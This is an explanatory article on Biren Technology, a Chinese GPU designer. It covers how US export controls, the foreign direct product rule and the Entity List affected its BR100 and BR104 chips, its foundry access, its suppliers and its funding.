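# Biren Technology: a Chinese GPU maker under US export controls

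## What is Biren, and how can US rules reach a company in Shanghai?

Biren Technology (壁仞科技), formally Shanghai Biren Technology Co., Ltd., is a Chinese company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. GPUs are named for their first use, drawing computer graphics, but Biren's are built for data centres, where customers use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

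Biren was founded in 2019. In August 2022 it announced the BR100 chip and claimed a world record for computing power. By the end of October it had reportedly lost its manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A year later the US government put Biren on the Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to. Biren turned to Chinese suppliers, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Its history is useful for judging what American controls on AI chips do, because they affected the company twice, first by covering the kind of chip it designed and then by naming the company itself.

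### The company and its people

Zhang Wen, a lawyer and manager by background, set up Biren in September 2019. He had run an LED chip maker and an investment fund, and came to Biren from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for image recognition, where he had been president since January 2018. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists him as chairman and chief executive.

Accounts of the founding differ. *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) names only Zhang. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) calls Jiao Guofang, formerly of Qualcomm and Huawei, a co-founder, and other accounts put Xu Lingjie, who later left, first. Biren's own account for investors gives only Zhang the title of founder. At incorporation, Zhang and an early investor, Liang Xiaoyao, each held half of the RMB 10 million in registered capital through nominees.

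The chip expertise came from people who joined soon afterwards. Zhou Hong, the chief technology officer and chief GPU architect, has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, at the American graphics company S3, briefly at Nvidia, and at Huawei's research arm in the United States. Linglan Zhang, the chief operating officer, who manages projects, production and quality, spent 14 years at AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Much of Biren's knowledge of GPU design therefore came with its staff, so a later ban on shipping goods to the company could not remove it.

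Biren also raised money quickly. In December 2019, three months after its incorporation, the Chinese venture capital firm Qiming Venture Partners and a second fund agreed to invest US$20.5 million. Biren raised about RMB 2.99 billion in five more rounds in 2020, and another RMB 1.55 billion in a 2021 round that included the insurer Ping An. Investors valued the company at about RMB 2.9 billion after its Series A round in mid-2020 and at RMB 11 billion after its Series B the following spring. Biren attributed the rise partly to technical milestones and partly to China's policy of self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

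Biren raised more than RMB 9 billion (roughly US$1.3 billion) before its listing, over half of it before the US rules of October 2022. It needed the money because it spent RMB 1.02 billion on research and development in 2022 and took in RMB 0.5 million in revenue.

### Why AI developers need GPUs

Most of the arithmetic in running an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions and yields nearly 17 million results. No result depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has far fewer, more versatile cores, designed to run a varied sequence of instructions quickly, so it does the same calculations much more slowly.

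Training a model means repeating this work an enormous number of times. A common rule of thumb estimates the total operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 95 years to do them, and 2,000 such chips would take about 17 days if they lost no time passing data to one another.

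Raw speed is only part of what a buyer pays for. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless memory supplies data fast enough, and a cluster's performance also depends on the links between its chips. Developers wrote much of the world's AI code for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to other chips takes effort. To reduce that effort, Biren has made its own software platform, BIRENSUPA, compatible with other GPU platforms.

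### From design software to data centre

Biren is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays other companies to make them.

1. Biren's architects decide what the chip should do and how its computing cores, memory and connections fit together. This is the company's own work.
2. Engineers turn that plan into a detailed layout of billions of transistors. They need electronic design automation (EDA) software, emulators that imitate the chip before it exists, and ready-made circuit blocks for routine functions such as the connection to a server. Biren buys most of these and contracts out some of the physical layout.
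3. The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. The foundry makes a set of masks, a kind of stencil, and uses them to build up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Biren has no plant of its own, so without a foundry its design remains a file.
4. A packaging company cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and mounts them on a base called a substrate. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that can feed the processor fast enough, goes beside them. One package may hold several dies that work as one chip: Biren's BR166 joins two dies of its earlier BR106. The memory, the substrate and the packaging all come from suppliers.
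5. Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on cards or modules. Biren installs its software, tests the hardware and integrates it into servers.
6. Partners add storage and networking, and the customer receives a server or an entire cluster. Biren Technology counts national computing centres, telecom operators and AI companies among its clients, and reports one cluster of 2,048 cards at a national computing centre.

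Biren's purchases for these steps also exposed it to US export rules. By its own assessment, about half of what it bought in 2022, RMB 323.8 million worth of goods and services, fell under those rules.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the relevant rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They involve two separate questions. The first is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that it falls under US jurisdiction. If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, a supplier has no obligations under the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The second is whether a particular transaction needs a licence, which depends on the item's classification, destination, use and recipient. Many transactions in items subject to the EAR don't need one.

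An item can come under the EAR in four main ways:

- It originated in the United States, wherever it is now.
- It is in the United States or passing through.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content. The threshold is usually 25% of the value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran, and for some kinds of content there is no minimum.
- It is foreign-made, and specified American technology or software played a part in making it.

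The first three would not normally cover a wafer from Taiwan, because it has never been in the United States and may contain no American parts. The fourth, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how an item was made rather than what it contains.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as whatever comes immediately from the use of a technology or a piece of software. The rule applies this definition twice, first to the equipment in a plant and then to what the plant makes. Suppose an American company develops the technology for a machine that lays thin films on silicon. The machine is a direct product of that technology, even if a factory in another country assembles it. If a Taiwanese foundry installs the machine and it is essential to production, it counts as a "major component" of the plant. Even testing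 equipment can qualify. The wafers from that plant then meet the technical half of the test, regardless of who owns the plant or where the silicon came from.

The other half of the test concerns where the wafer is going or who is involved in the deal. The supplier must have "knowledge" of this, which includes awareness of a high probability and can be inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts. The wafer is subject to the EAR only if both halves are met. When BIS applied this test to AI chips in 2022, every foundry making advanced chips used American equipment, so the technical half covered practically all of them.

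The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) also cover certain technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing a mask, wafer or die. If Biren designs an advanced chip with American software, the layout itself can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The rules can work without the cooperation of anyone in Shanghai, because whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the goods must get the licence. Liability is strict, so BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. Violators can be fined and lose their export privileges, and wilful violations can bring criminal charges. BIS mostly pursues suppliers rather than recipients. A Taiwanese foundry that lost its export privileges would lose access to the American machines, spare parts and software it runs on, a greater loss than any start-up's order.

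The same rule formally applies to a Chinese foundry that uses American machines, because it covers plants anywhere outside the United States. The threat is probably weaker for Chinese foundries, since a company that the US government has already cut off from much American equipment has less to lose.

### A type of chip and a named company

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the foreign direct product rule in two ways that matter for Biren. The first is a control on advanced chips and computers that contain them. BIS introduced it on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a chip falls under this control depends on its performance, not the buyer's reputation, so a Chinese university and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same control.

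The other control applies to named companies, through the Entity List. An ordinary listing requires a licence for goods that are already subject to the EAR, which might not include a simple chip from Taiwan. For some companies, BIS therefore adds a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the foreign direct product rule to nearly anything they order from a plant with American equipment. Biren received that designation in October 2023.

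| | Control on a type of chip | Control on a named company (footnote 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Advanced chips and related computers in specified classes | Any product of the specified US technology, however modest |
| Buyers covered | Buyers in China and certain other countries, and companies based there that buy elsewhere | The named company, wherever it buys |
| Purchases through a middleman | Covered if the supplier knows the destination | Covered if the supplier knows the goods are for the named company's products |
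| Effect of making the chip slower | Can take it out of the control | None |

The last row matters most to a chip designer. A company can respond to a control on a type of chip by redesigning its product to stay below the threshold, which lets it keep its foundry. Once the company is on the list with footnote 4, a slower design does not help, and it needs a licence, removal from the list, or suppliers whose goods fall outside the rule.

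### Why governments control chips

The US government says it needs these curbs to keep advanced technology from China's military, Cha and Li report. One reason to restrict chips in particular is that the other things AI depends on are harder to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing and send them across a border undetected, and it is hard to stop skilled people from moving and taking their knowledge with them.

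Every chip has to be made, packaged and shipped, and a government that knows how many chips a country has obtained can estimate how much computing it can do. In 2022, only TSMC and Samsung made the most advanced chips for outside customers on any scale, three companies made nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the lithography machines that the newest processes require. A regulator that can influence those companies does not have to watch every buyer.

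The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since made more use of these chokepoints. In December 2024 it added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, and in 2025 it issued a rule meant to help foundries and packaging companies comply with the chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The argument has limits. AI chips are small enough to smuggle, and a count of legal sales misses smuggled chips. The short list of manufacturers can also grow. Customers that the established suppliers turn away have a strong reason to fund new ones, even if the new suppliers' chips are worse and cost more, and a government that wants its own chip industry may help pay.

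### Timeline

- September 2019: Zhang Wen founds Biren in Shanghai.
- 2021: Biren completes the design of its first chip, the BR106, and sends it for manufacture.
- August 2022: Biren announces the BR100.
- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its controls on advanced chips.
- October 2022: Journalists report that TSMC has suspended production for Biren.
- 2023: Biren begins mass production of the BR106.
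- 17 October 2023: BIS adds Biren and several subsidiaries to the Entity List.
- 2 January 2026: Biren's shares begin trading in Hong Kong.

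## What was the BR100, and why did TSMC stop making it?

On 9 August 2022, Biren announced the BR100, a data-centre GPU with two dies in one package. According to Li, Zhang Wen said its peak computing power was more than three times that of foreign flagships. Later that month, Biren's chief technology officer, Hong Zhou (Mike Hong in English), and Xu Lingjie explained the design at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies present new processors. Most public figures for the chip come from their slides, *壁仞TM BR100 GPGPU* (2022).

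At that point, Biren was sending its leading customers samples of the BR104, a smaller version of the BR100 with one die, and expected volume production in the last quarter of the year. The BR100 would not reach the sample stage until that quarter, according to Demler's *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds*. HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* called the announcement basically a paper launch because Biren had not shown the chip working in public.

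### Two dies in one package

The BR100 has 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres of silicon. The machines that print circuits on a wafer can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so Biren used two identical dies of 537 square millimetres each. Using two dies also reduces waste, because a defect that ruins a die ruins half as much silicon. Hong and Xu claimed 20% better yield and 30% more performance than a single-die design would have had, but they did not show how they calculated either number.

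TSMC made the BR100's two dies on its 7 nm process, the generation that Nvidia used for its A100. It joined them using its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging, which places the dies and their memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) says this packaging made possible the 896 GB/s link between the dies, which lets them share work as one chip. Biren therefore depended on TSMC for both the dies and the packaging.

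The BR104 has one die where the BR100 has two, with half the memory and half the peak speed. It comes on a card that draws up to 300 watts and fits an ordinary server slot. The BR100 draws up to 550 watts and comes as a module for a purpose-built server that holds eight. Because both products use the same die, Biren needed only one tape-out (the costly step of sending a finished layout to the foundry). That saved money in 2022, but it also meant that both chips depended on the same die when the export rules arrived.

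### Where the 2,048 TOPS come from

Most of the BR100's speed comes from 512 matrix engines, which Biren calls T-cores. According to the slides, each can do 1,024 multiplications and 1,024 additions per clock cycle in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Chips and Cheese gives the clock speed as 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second. Multiplying these figures gives about 1,050 trillion operations a second, close to the 1,024 trillion that Biren advertised. The advertised 8-bit rate is twice that, which is the headline figure of 2,048 TOPS. 8-bit numbers are less precise, but they are often good enough for running a trained model.

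The headline figure fairly describes the hardware's maximum performance, which the chip would reach only if every engine had data to work on in every cycle.

Biren's figure of 256 trillion 32-bit operations a second for the BR100 is not directly comparable with the 60 trillion for Nvidia's H100, although HotHardware compared the two and found that Biren's made the Nvidia chip look puny. The BR100's 8,192 general-purpose cores could manage only about 16 trillion at 1 GHz, so the rest must come from its matrix engines. Nvidia's figure covers only the H100's general-purpose cores. For matrix work, Nvidia steers developers to a shortened format called TF32, which runs far faster.

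According to Chips and Cheese, the BR100 also doesn't support 64-bit numbers. That hardly matters for AI, but it makes the chip unsuitable for much scientific simulation, which the A100 and H100 can do.

### Memory bandwidth and external bandwidth

Hong and Xu listed "2.3TB/s external I/O bandwidth", a figure that is easy to mistake for the speed of the chip's memory. The memory is slower than that. ZOMI, in *壁仞芯片剖析*, a set of Chinese lecture slides on the chip, gives three separate rates:

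- 1.64 TB/s between the processor and its 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM2E, the generation then in common use)
- 512 GB/s over BLink, Biren's own links between GPUs
- 128 GB/s over PCI Express, the standard connection to the host server

They add up to 2.28 TB/s, so the figure on Biren's slide is almost certainly the sum of all three. The memory's 4,096-bit width also supports this. At 1.64 TB/s, each line carries 3.2 billion bits a second, a normal speed for HBM2E. A rate of 2.3 TB/s would need about 4.5 billion, well beyond what memory makers rated HBM2E for.

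The BR100's eight BLink connections allow eight of the chips in a server to connect directly to one another. In a launch report by Huanqiu, Xu divided the 512 GB/s of bandwidth into 448 within the server and 64 to the outside. That fits seven links to the other chips and one leading outside, at 64 GB/s each. Fast links matter in training because the chips must keep exchanging results, and link speed later mattered under the export rules too.

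### On paper: the A100 and the H100

Zhang's "more than three times" is relative to the A100, which Nvidia had been selling since 2020 and was about to replace with the H100. ZOMI compares all three chips, but the H100 speeds there appear to include sparsity, while the A100 speeds do not. Sparsity lets a chip skip zeros in a specially pruned model, which doubles its theoretical speed. The table below removes this effect by halving the H100's figure. The memory bandwidths for the Nvidia chips come from Nvidia's specifications.

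| | BR100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm |
| Transistors | 77 billion | 54 billion | 80 billion |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 2,048 TOPS | 624 TOPS | about 2,000 TOPS |
| Memory | 64 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.64 TB/s | about 2.0 TB/s | about 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other GPUs | 512 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 550 W | 400 W | 700 W |

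The BR100's peak speed would have been 3.3 times the A100's and level with that of the H100, which used a newer manufacturing process. That is remarkable for a first product from a three-year-old company.

The BR100's memory bandwidth was low relative to its computing speed. The chip could do about 620 16-bit operations for every byte it could fetch from memory, compared with roughly 155 for the A100. To compensate, Biren put more than 300 MB of memory on the dies, so that the engines could reuse data without fetching it again. The A100 has a 40 MB cache for the same purpose. This works well when the chip multiplies large matrices, because it uses each number many times. But when a large language model writes text for a few users at once, the chip has to read nearly all the model's parameters for each new token, so the on-die memory helps less. The BR100 might well have been slower than an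 A100 at that task.

### What Biren's chips did in tests

In Biren's own tests, the BR100 ran five AI models 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as the A100, with an average of about 2.6. Hong and Xu showed these results in a bar chart, without the software versions or settings that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

A better check came in September 2022 from MLPerf Inference 2.1, a round of standard tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Inference means running a trained model. Biren entered the "closed" division, where every company must do the same mathematics, so nobody can win by simplifying the model. The entry used the BR104, not the BR100, and covered two of the six models: ResNet-50, which classifies images, and BERT, which processes language, at the stricter of two accuracy levels.

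Eight BR104 cards processed 424,600 images a second on ResNet-50 and 22,100 text samples a second on BERT, according to a statement that Biren supplied through MLCommons and that Russell (2022) reprinted in *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*. Both results are for the "offline" mode, where the system gets all the data at once. Dividing them by eight gives per-card figures that can be compared with the single-GPU Nvidia results in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Clean Sweeps MLPerf AI Benchmarks With Hopper H100 GPU*.

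| Samples per second, per GPU | BR104 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 53,100 | 41,893 | 81,292 |
| BERT | about 2,760 | 1,757 | 7,921 |

The BR104 was 27% faster than the A100 on ResNet-50, an image model, and 57% faster on BERT, a language model. Its peak speed is 64% higher than the A100's, so it achieved most of its theoretical advantage on BERT but less than half of it on ResNet-50. It reached about two-thirds of the H100's speed on ResNet-50 and about a third on BERT.

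Part of the H100's lead on BERT came from a new 8-bit format. Nvidia said the format let the H100 meet the stricter accuracy level at 8-bit speed, whereas earlier chips had needed 16 bits. Nvidia entered the H100 as a preview, before it was on general sale, and expected better software to widen the gap.

TechInsights' *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* praised the BR104 for doing this at 300 watts, less than either Nvidia chip. The A100 module is rated at 400 watts, but Nvidia also sold the A100 as a 300-watt card. Eight of those cards in a Lenovo server classified about 318,000 images a second in the same round. Eight BR104 cards were a third faster at the same rated power.

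Nobody outside Biren has published a comparable measurement of the BR100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* pointed out that a BR100 exactly twice as fast as the BR104 would beat the H100 on images. It would still lose on BERT, at about 5,500 samples a second. Exact doubling is optimistic, because the two dies share 550 watts and have to exchange data. Inference tests are also a poor guide to training, where the links between chips matter far more.

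The BR104, at least, was a working chip that outran the A100 on two common tasks.

### The October 2022 threshold

BIS released its controls on advanced chips a month after those results. A chip fell under them if it met two tests:

1. Its speed in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more. (BIS later named this score "total processing performance".)
2. It could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions and all connections together, but leaving out volatile memory such as HBM.

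The Bureau of Industry and Security also specified how to determine a chip's speed and transfer rate. The speed is the theoretical maximum with every processing unit running at once. Both figures are the highest that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip supports several number formats, the rule uses the one with the highest score.

The BR100's score is therefore based on its advertised peak, not its MLPerf results. At 8 bits, the score is 2,048 × 8 = 16,384, more than three times the threshold. BF16 gives the same score (1,024 × 16).

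The BR100's transfer rate was much closer to the threshold. Its 1.64 TB/s of memory bandwidth does not count, which leaves 512 GB/s over BLink and 128 GB/s over PCI Express, a total of 640 GB/s. The BR100 as launched met both tests, but it exceeded the 600 GB/s transfer-rate threshold by only 40 GB/s. With seven BLink links instead of eight, its total would have been 576 GB/s and fallen below the threshold.

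The BR104 scores 1,024 × 8 = 8,192, also well over 4,800. But ZOMI lists only 192 GB/s of BLink bandwidth for it, and adding PCI Express brings the total to 320 GB/s, just over half the threshold. The October 2022 control applied only to chips that met both tests, so it did not cover the BR104, going by the chip's published figures.

### TSMC's suspension

The chip controls, and the foreign direct product rule that extended them to foundries abroad, took effect on 21 October 2022. Within days, Bloomberg News reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that TSMC had suspended production of advanced chips for Biren. According to the report, TSMC acted on public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100, but had not yet decided whether they met the American threshold.

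Other reporting, also based on unnamed sources, said Biren had concluded that the chips TSMC made for it fell outside the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because Biren could be right about the BR104 even if TSMC was right to worry about the BR100.

One likely reason TSMC stopped work on both the BR100 and the BR104 is that they share a die. BIS applied its thresholds to wafers as well as finished chips, and dies on the same wafer can become either product until they are packaged. Each die also has the 896 GB/s connection used to link it to a second die in the BR100. The control covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so a cautious lawyer could question whether the BR104's unused connection counted.

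TSMC also had an incentive to stop, since it had far more to lose from violating the export controls than from dropping Biren's orders. It could have applied for a licence, but BIS had announced that it would presume against granting one. If Bloomberg's source was right about why TSMC stopped, Biren's launch publicity also hurt the company, which had spent August publicly claiming that its chip was three times as fast as an A100.

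Later press reports described Biren lowering the BR100's published specifications, a sensible move under a rule that relies on the manufacturer's own figures.

Later reports described layoffs of about a third of Biren's staff. These also relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Layoffs would not be surprising, since Biren had planned to start volume production that quarter and had lost its only way to do so.

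### How the 2023 revision caught the BR104

Chipmakers could get around the transfer-rate test by keeping a fast processor and slowing down its links. Nvidia did this within weeks with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600, and sold it in China.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route. The revised rule kept the threshold of 4,800 but, as the National Law Review put it, removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the die area in square millimetres, and described it as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. Without this test, a company could buy many small chips that each score below 4,800 and combine them. Under the new test, the strictest controls also cover chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more.

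| | Score (TOPS × 8) | Transfer rate | Covered under the 2022 rule? | Covered under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 | 16,384 | 640 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| BR104 | 8,192 | 320 GB/s | No | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

The BR104 also exceeds the new rule's density threshold of 5.92, with a density of about 15. To get below the threshold on a die of the same size, Biren would have had to cut the chip's speed by about 60%, to just under 400 TOPS, and the chip would still have faced lighter controls.

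The change came too late to matter much to Biren, because the new thresholds took effect on 17 November 2023, a month after BIS had put the company on the Entity List.

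## What did the Entity List do to Biren, and how did it keep making chips?

The Entity List designation of 17 October 2023 applied to everything Biren bought that fell under US jurisdiction, including software and simple parts that performance thresholds would not have restricted.

BIS (2023) named 13 Chinese companies in its notice, and eight of them were Biren's. They included the parent, under its old name, Shanghai Biren Intelligent Technology, and subsidiaries in Beijing, Guangzhou, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Zhuhai. One of the eight, Suzhou Xinyan Holdings, did not carry the Biren name. Three of the other five companies belonged to Moore Threads, another Chinese GPU designer.

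BIS said it listed the companies because they develop advanced computing chips, which can supply AI for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It named no military customer and accused Biren of no violation. It objected to the chips' possible uses, which are also the reason for the performance thresholds.

The terms were severe:

- Suppliers need a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to the EAR.
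- BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so an applicant starts from "no" and has to argue its way out.
- Footnote 4 widens "subject to the EAR" to cover foreign-made goods that would otherwise fall outside it.

Goods already on their way on 17 October could still arrive until mid-November. Biren could keep using what it already owned, but it could not get more copies or newer versions. That matters for chip-design software, which loses value without updates.

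A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

### May a foundry abroad make a Biren wafer?

Suppose Biren asks a Taiwanese foundry for a small chip that controls the power supply on its server boards. The chip does no AI calculations and scores almost nothing under the performance rules. The foundry would have to work through four steps:

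1. It looks at its own plant. American machines deposit and etch the layers on its wafers, so the wafers meet the technical half of the foreign direct product rule.
2. It looks at the customer. Biren is the buyer and has a footnote 4 designation, so the other half is met too. The wafer is now subject to the EAR, even though it has never been near the United States.
3. It looks up Biren's entry on the list, which requires a licence for all such items. There is no exemption for simple chips.
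4. It can apply for the licence, but BIS presumes that it will refuse.

So the answer is no, unless BIS makes an exception.

The licence requirement also applies to Chinese foundries, because BIS requires a licence for transfers within China as well as exports to it. On a plain reading, a Shanghai foundry that relies on American machines needs a licence to deliver wafers to Biren in the same city.

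Biren nevertheless told investors in December 2025 that it does not buy or use items subject to US export controls. Its American lawyers concluded that its dealings with manufacturers comply with US law. Outsiders can't check that conclusion without knowing which foundry Biren uses and what machines are in it.

### What the listing cost

Biren said the Entity List designation led it to book a special loss of RMB 108.7 million on certain assets in 2023, close to a tenth of that year's operating loss. It said its companies on the list also stopped buying some essential items from their previous suppliers. Biren replaced these items with Chinese products or developed its own, and by December 2025 it said the change was complete.

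This was a big job because about half of Biren's purchases in 2022 had fallen under US rules. Biren does not name its suppliers, but its descriptions of the largest ones show high turnover among them.

| Period | Largest supplier | What it provided | Supplier since | Purchases (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supplier A | Raw materials and design services | 2020 | 129.0 |
| 2023 | Supplier A | Raw materials and design services | 2020 | 99.4 |
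| 2024 | Supplier I | Contract production and services | 2024 | 162.5 |
| First half of 2025 | Supplier K | Raw materials | 2024 | 308.1 |

Supplier A, a design company specialising in high-performance computing, dropped out of Biren's five largest suppliers after 2023. By the first half of 2025, all five were companies Biren had started buying from in 2024 or later.

Biren still maintains that the listing did no material harm to its products or sales. It says that the Chinese replacements don't significantly reduce performance, that they should lower costs in the long run, and that no investor or customer has left because of the listing. Its revenue grew more than fivefold in 2024, which suggests that it could still get chips made.

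But Biren was reassuring prospective shareholders, and its claim covers only the listing's added effect on the company as it stood in October 2023, a year after TSMC's reported suspension. Much of the damage may already have been done by then. There is also little sign yet of lower costs. Biren's gross margin fell from 76% in 2023 to 32% in the first half of 2025. Biren blames a shift towards cheaper products, but the published figures don't separate that from the cost of changing suppliers.

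Even without the listing, the revised chip thresholds would have cut the BR104 off from foreign foundries a month later. The listing also deprived Biren of everything below those thresholds, such as updates to design software, ready-made circuit blocks and any simpler chip it might have designed to stay within the rules. Biren survived, but describing the effect as "no material harm" understates it.

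### The chips Biren has sold since

Biren no longer sells anything called the BR100 or BR104. Its data-centre range consists of three chips with other names.

| Chip | Design | Mass production | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR106 | One die | January 2023 | Training and running models in data centres |
| BR110 | Separate chip with the same architecture | October 2024 | Running models, including in robots and industrial equipment |
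| BR166 | Two BR106 dies in one package | August 2025 | Training and running large models |

The BR106 is almost certainly the BR104 under a new name, or a close revision of it. Biren calls the BR106 its first chip and dates its tape-out to 2021. The only other tape-out it reports before the end of 2022 is the BR110's, which leaves no other die that could have been inside the chips it announced in August 2022. One BR106 module, the 106M, also matches the BR104's published power draw of 300 watts and interconnect bandwidth of 192 GB/s.

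The BR166 revives the BR100's design. It has two dies joined by an 896 GB/s connection, as the BR100 did, and its air-cooled module draws the same 550 watts. Biren says the BR166 has twice the BR106's peak computing power, memory and interconnect bandwidth.

Biren gives the BR166's interconnect bandwidth as 576 GB/s, down from the BR100's total of 640 GB/s. Removing one BLink connection from the BR100 would have given the same 576 GB/s, just under the limit in the October 2022 rule. That limit was removed long before the BR166 went on sale, and Biren was on the Entity List anyway, so the lower figure seems to be left over from an earlier attempt to comply.

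Biren lost much more time on its two-die chip than on its single-die chip. It had planned volume production of the single-die BR104 for the end of 2022 and started on the BR106, also a single-die chip, in January 2023. TSMC may have finished enough wafers before it stopped, or it may have resumed work on a chip that the 2022 rule apparently didn't cover. Biren has not said which. Biren had planned to send customers samples of the two-die BR100 in late 2022, but the two-die BR166 entered mass production almost three years after that. The Entity List and the earlier US chip controls together probably caused most of this delay.

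### Who makes the dies and the memory?

Biren does not disclose its foundry and has not confirmed press reports that it uses SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC is the obvious candidate because it was the only Chinese foundry known to be making 7 nm-class chips in volume when Biren needed a replacement.

Biren's early sales could all have come from wafers it had in storage before the listing, which it was allowed to keep and use. It sold 12,150 BR106 chips in the two and a half years to June 2025. If each die measures 537 square millimetres, like the BR104's, a standard wafer holds about 100 dies. Even if half the dies were defective, about 240 wafers would have been enough.

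The BR166 is better evidence of a new source. Biren says it started manufacturing the chip in 2024 and finished checking the results of its tape-out in 2025. If the BR166 were just two old BR106 dies in a new package, it probably wouldn't need its own tape-out. A second tape-out would make sense if Biren had moved the BR106 die to a Chinese plant, because a layout made for one foundry's process doesn't work in another's, and engineers have to redo much of the physical design and pay for new masks. But this is an inference, and a change to the packaging design might also explain the tape-out.

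Biren must also have replaced TSMC for packaging. TSMC had joined the BR100's dies with its CoWoS process, and Biren now says that all the affected supplies come from Chinese companies or its own engineers.

The memory is harder to explain. Biren does not say who makes the four memory modules in each BR166 package, and the three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, are not Chinese. A "domestic supplier" of memory could therefore be a Chinese dealer with imported stock. Supplier K, which sold Biren RMB 308.1 million of raw materials in six months, is described only as a company in "computer technology development", which sounds more like a dealer than a memory manufacturer.

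Biren's inventories roughly quadrupled in the first half of 2025, from RMB 152.9 million to RMB 599.8 million, shortly after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. Biren says it buys key materials early in case of shortages. If those materials include foreign memory, part of its production depends on a stock that it may struggle to replace.

### Who paid for it

An Entity List designation restricts a company's access to goods, software and technology, but it does not forbid anyone to lend the company money or buy its shares. Biren needed the money, as it was spending about RMB 109 million a month in 2024 and more than twice that in the first half of 2025, mainly because it was paying for materials in advance.

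Local governments helped Biren. Guangzhou pledged support in 2023, and Biren set up a subsidiary there that September. Little of the money can have come through share purchases, because investors put only RMB 50 million into Biren's equity in 2023 and nothing in 2024. Biren's accounts for those years show convertible bonds (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), so the support may have come in that form.

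Equity investment in Biren resumed in 2025, with funds backed by the Shanghai government taking part. The company raised RMB 2.4 billion in the first half of the year and another RMB 1.9 billion in July and August, together nearly half of all the money it raised before its listing.

Biren had been preparing to list in Shanghai but switched to Hong Kong in the first half of 2025. The offering raised HK$5.58 billion. The shares sold for HK$19.60 each, nearly 80% more than investors had paid the previous summer, and rose another 76% on the first day of trading. Biren planned to spend 85% of the proceeds on research and development. It sold more shares in July 2026.

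Without its stock market listing, Biren would have had to find other money fairly soon. It had about RMB 3.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of October 2025. That would have lasted nearly three years at its average spending rate in 2022–2024, but only about 14 months at its early 2025 rate.

### What American investors may do

A separate set of US rules, the Treasury Department's outbound investment regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit Americans from investing in companies on the Entity List that design, make or package advanced chips, and from knowingly directing others to do so. Biren probably falls under the ban because it designs chips.

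An exception covers publicly traded shares, as long as the buyer gets no more say than an ordinary minority shareholder. Biren's lawyers advised that this exception did not cover shares sold in the offering. An American fund therefore could not buy Biren shares at the offer price at the end of December 2025, but it could buy them on the exchange a few days later.

The ban keeps American venture capital out of Biren's private funding rounds, along with the advice and contacts that often come with it. It limits the total money available to Biren much less, because Chinese investors and local governments replaced the American money in 2025, and Americans who buy Biren's shares on the exchange still support the price at which it can sell new ones.

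### Rules against indirect purchases

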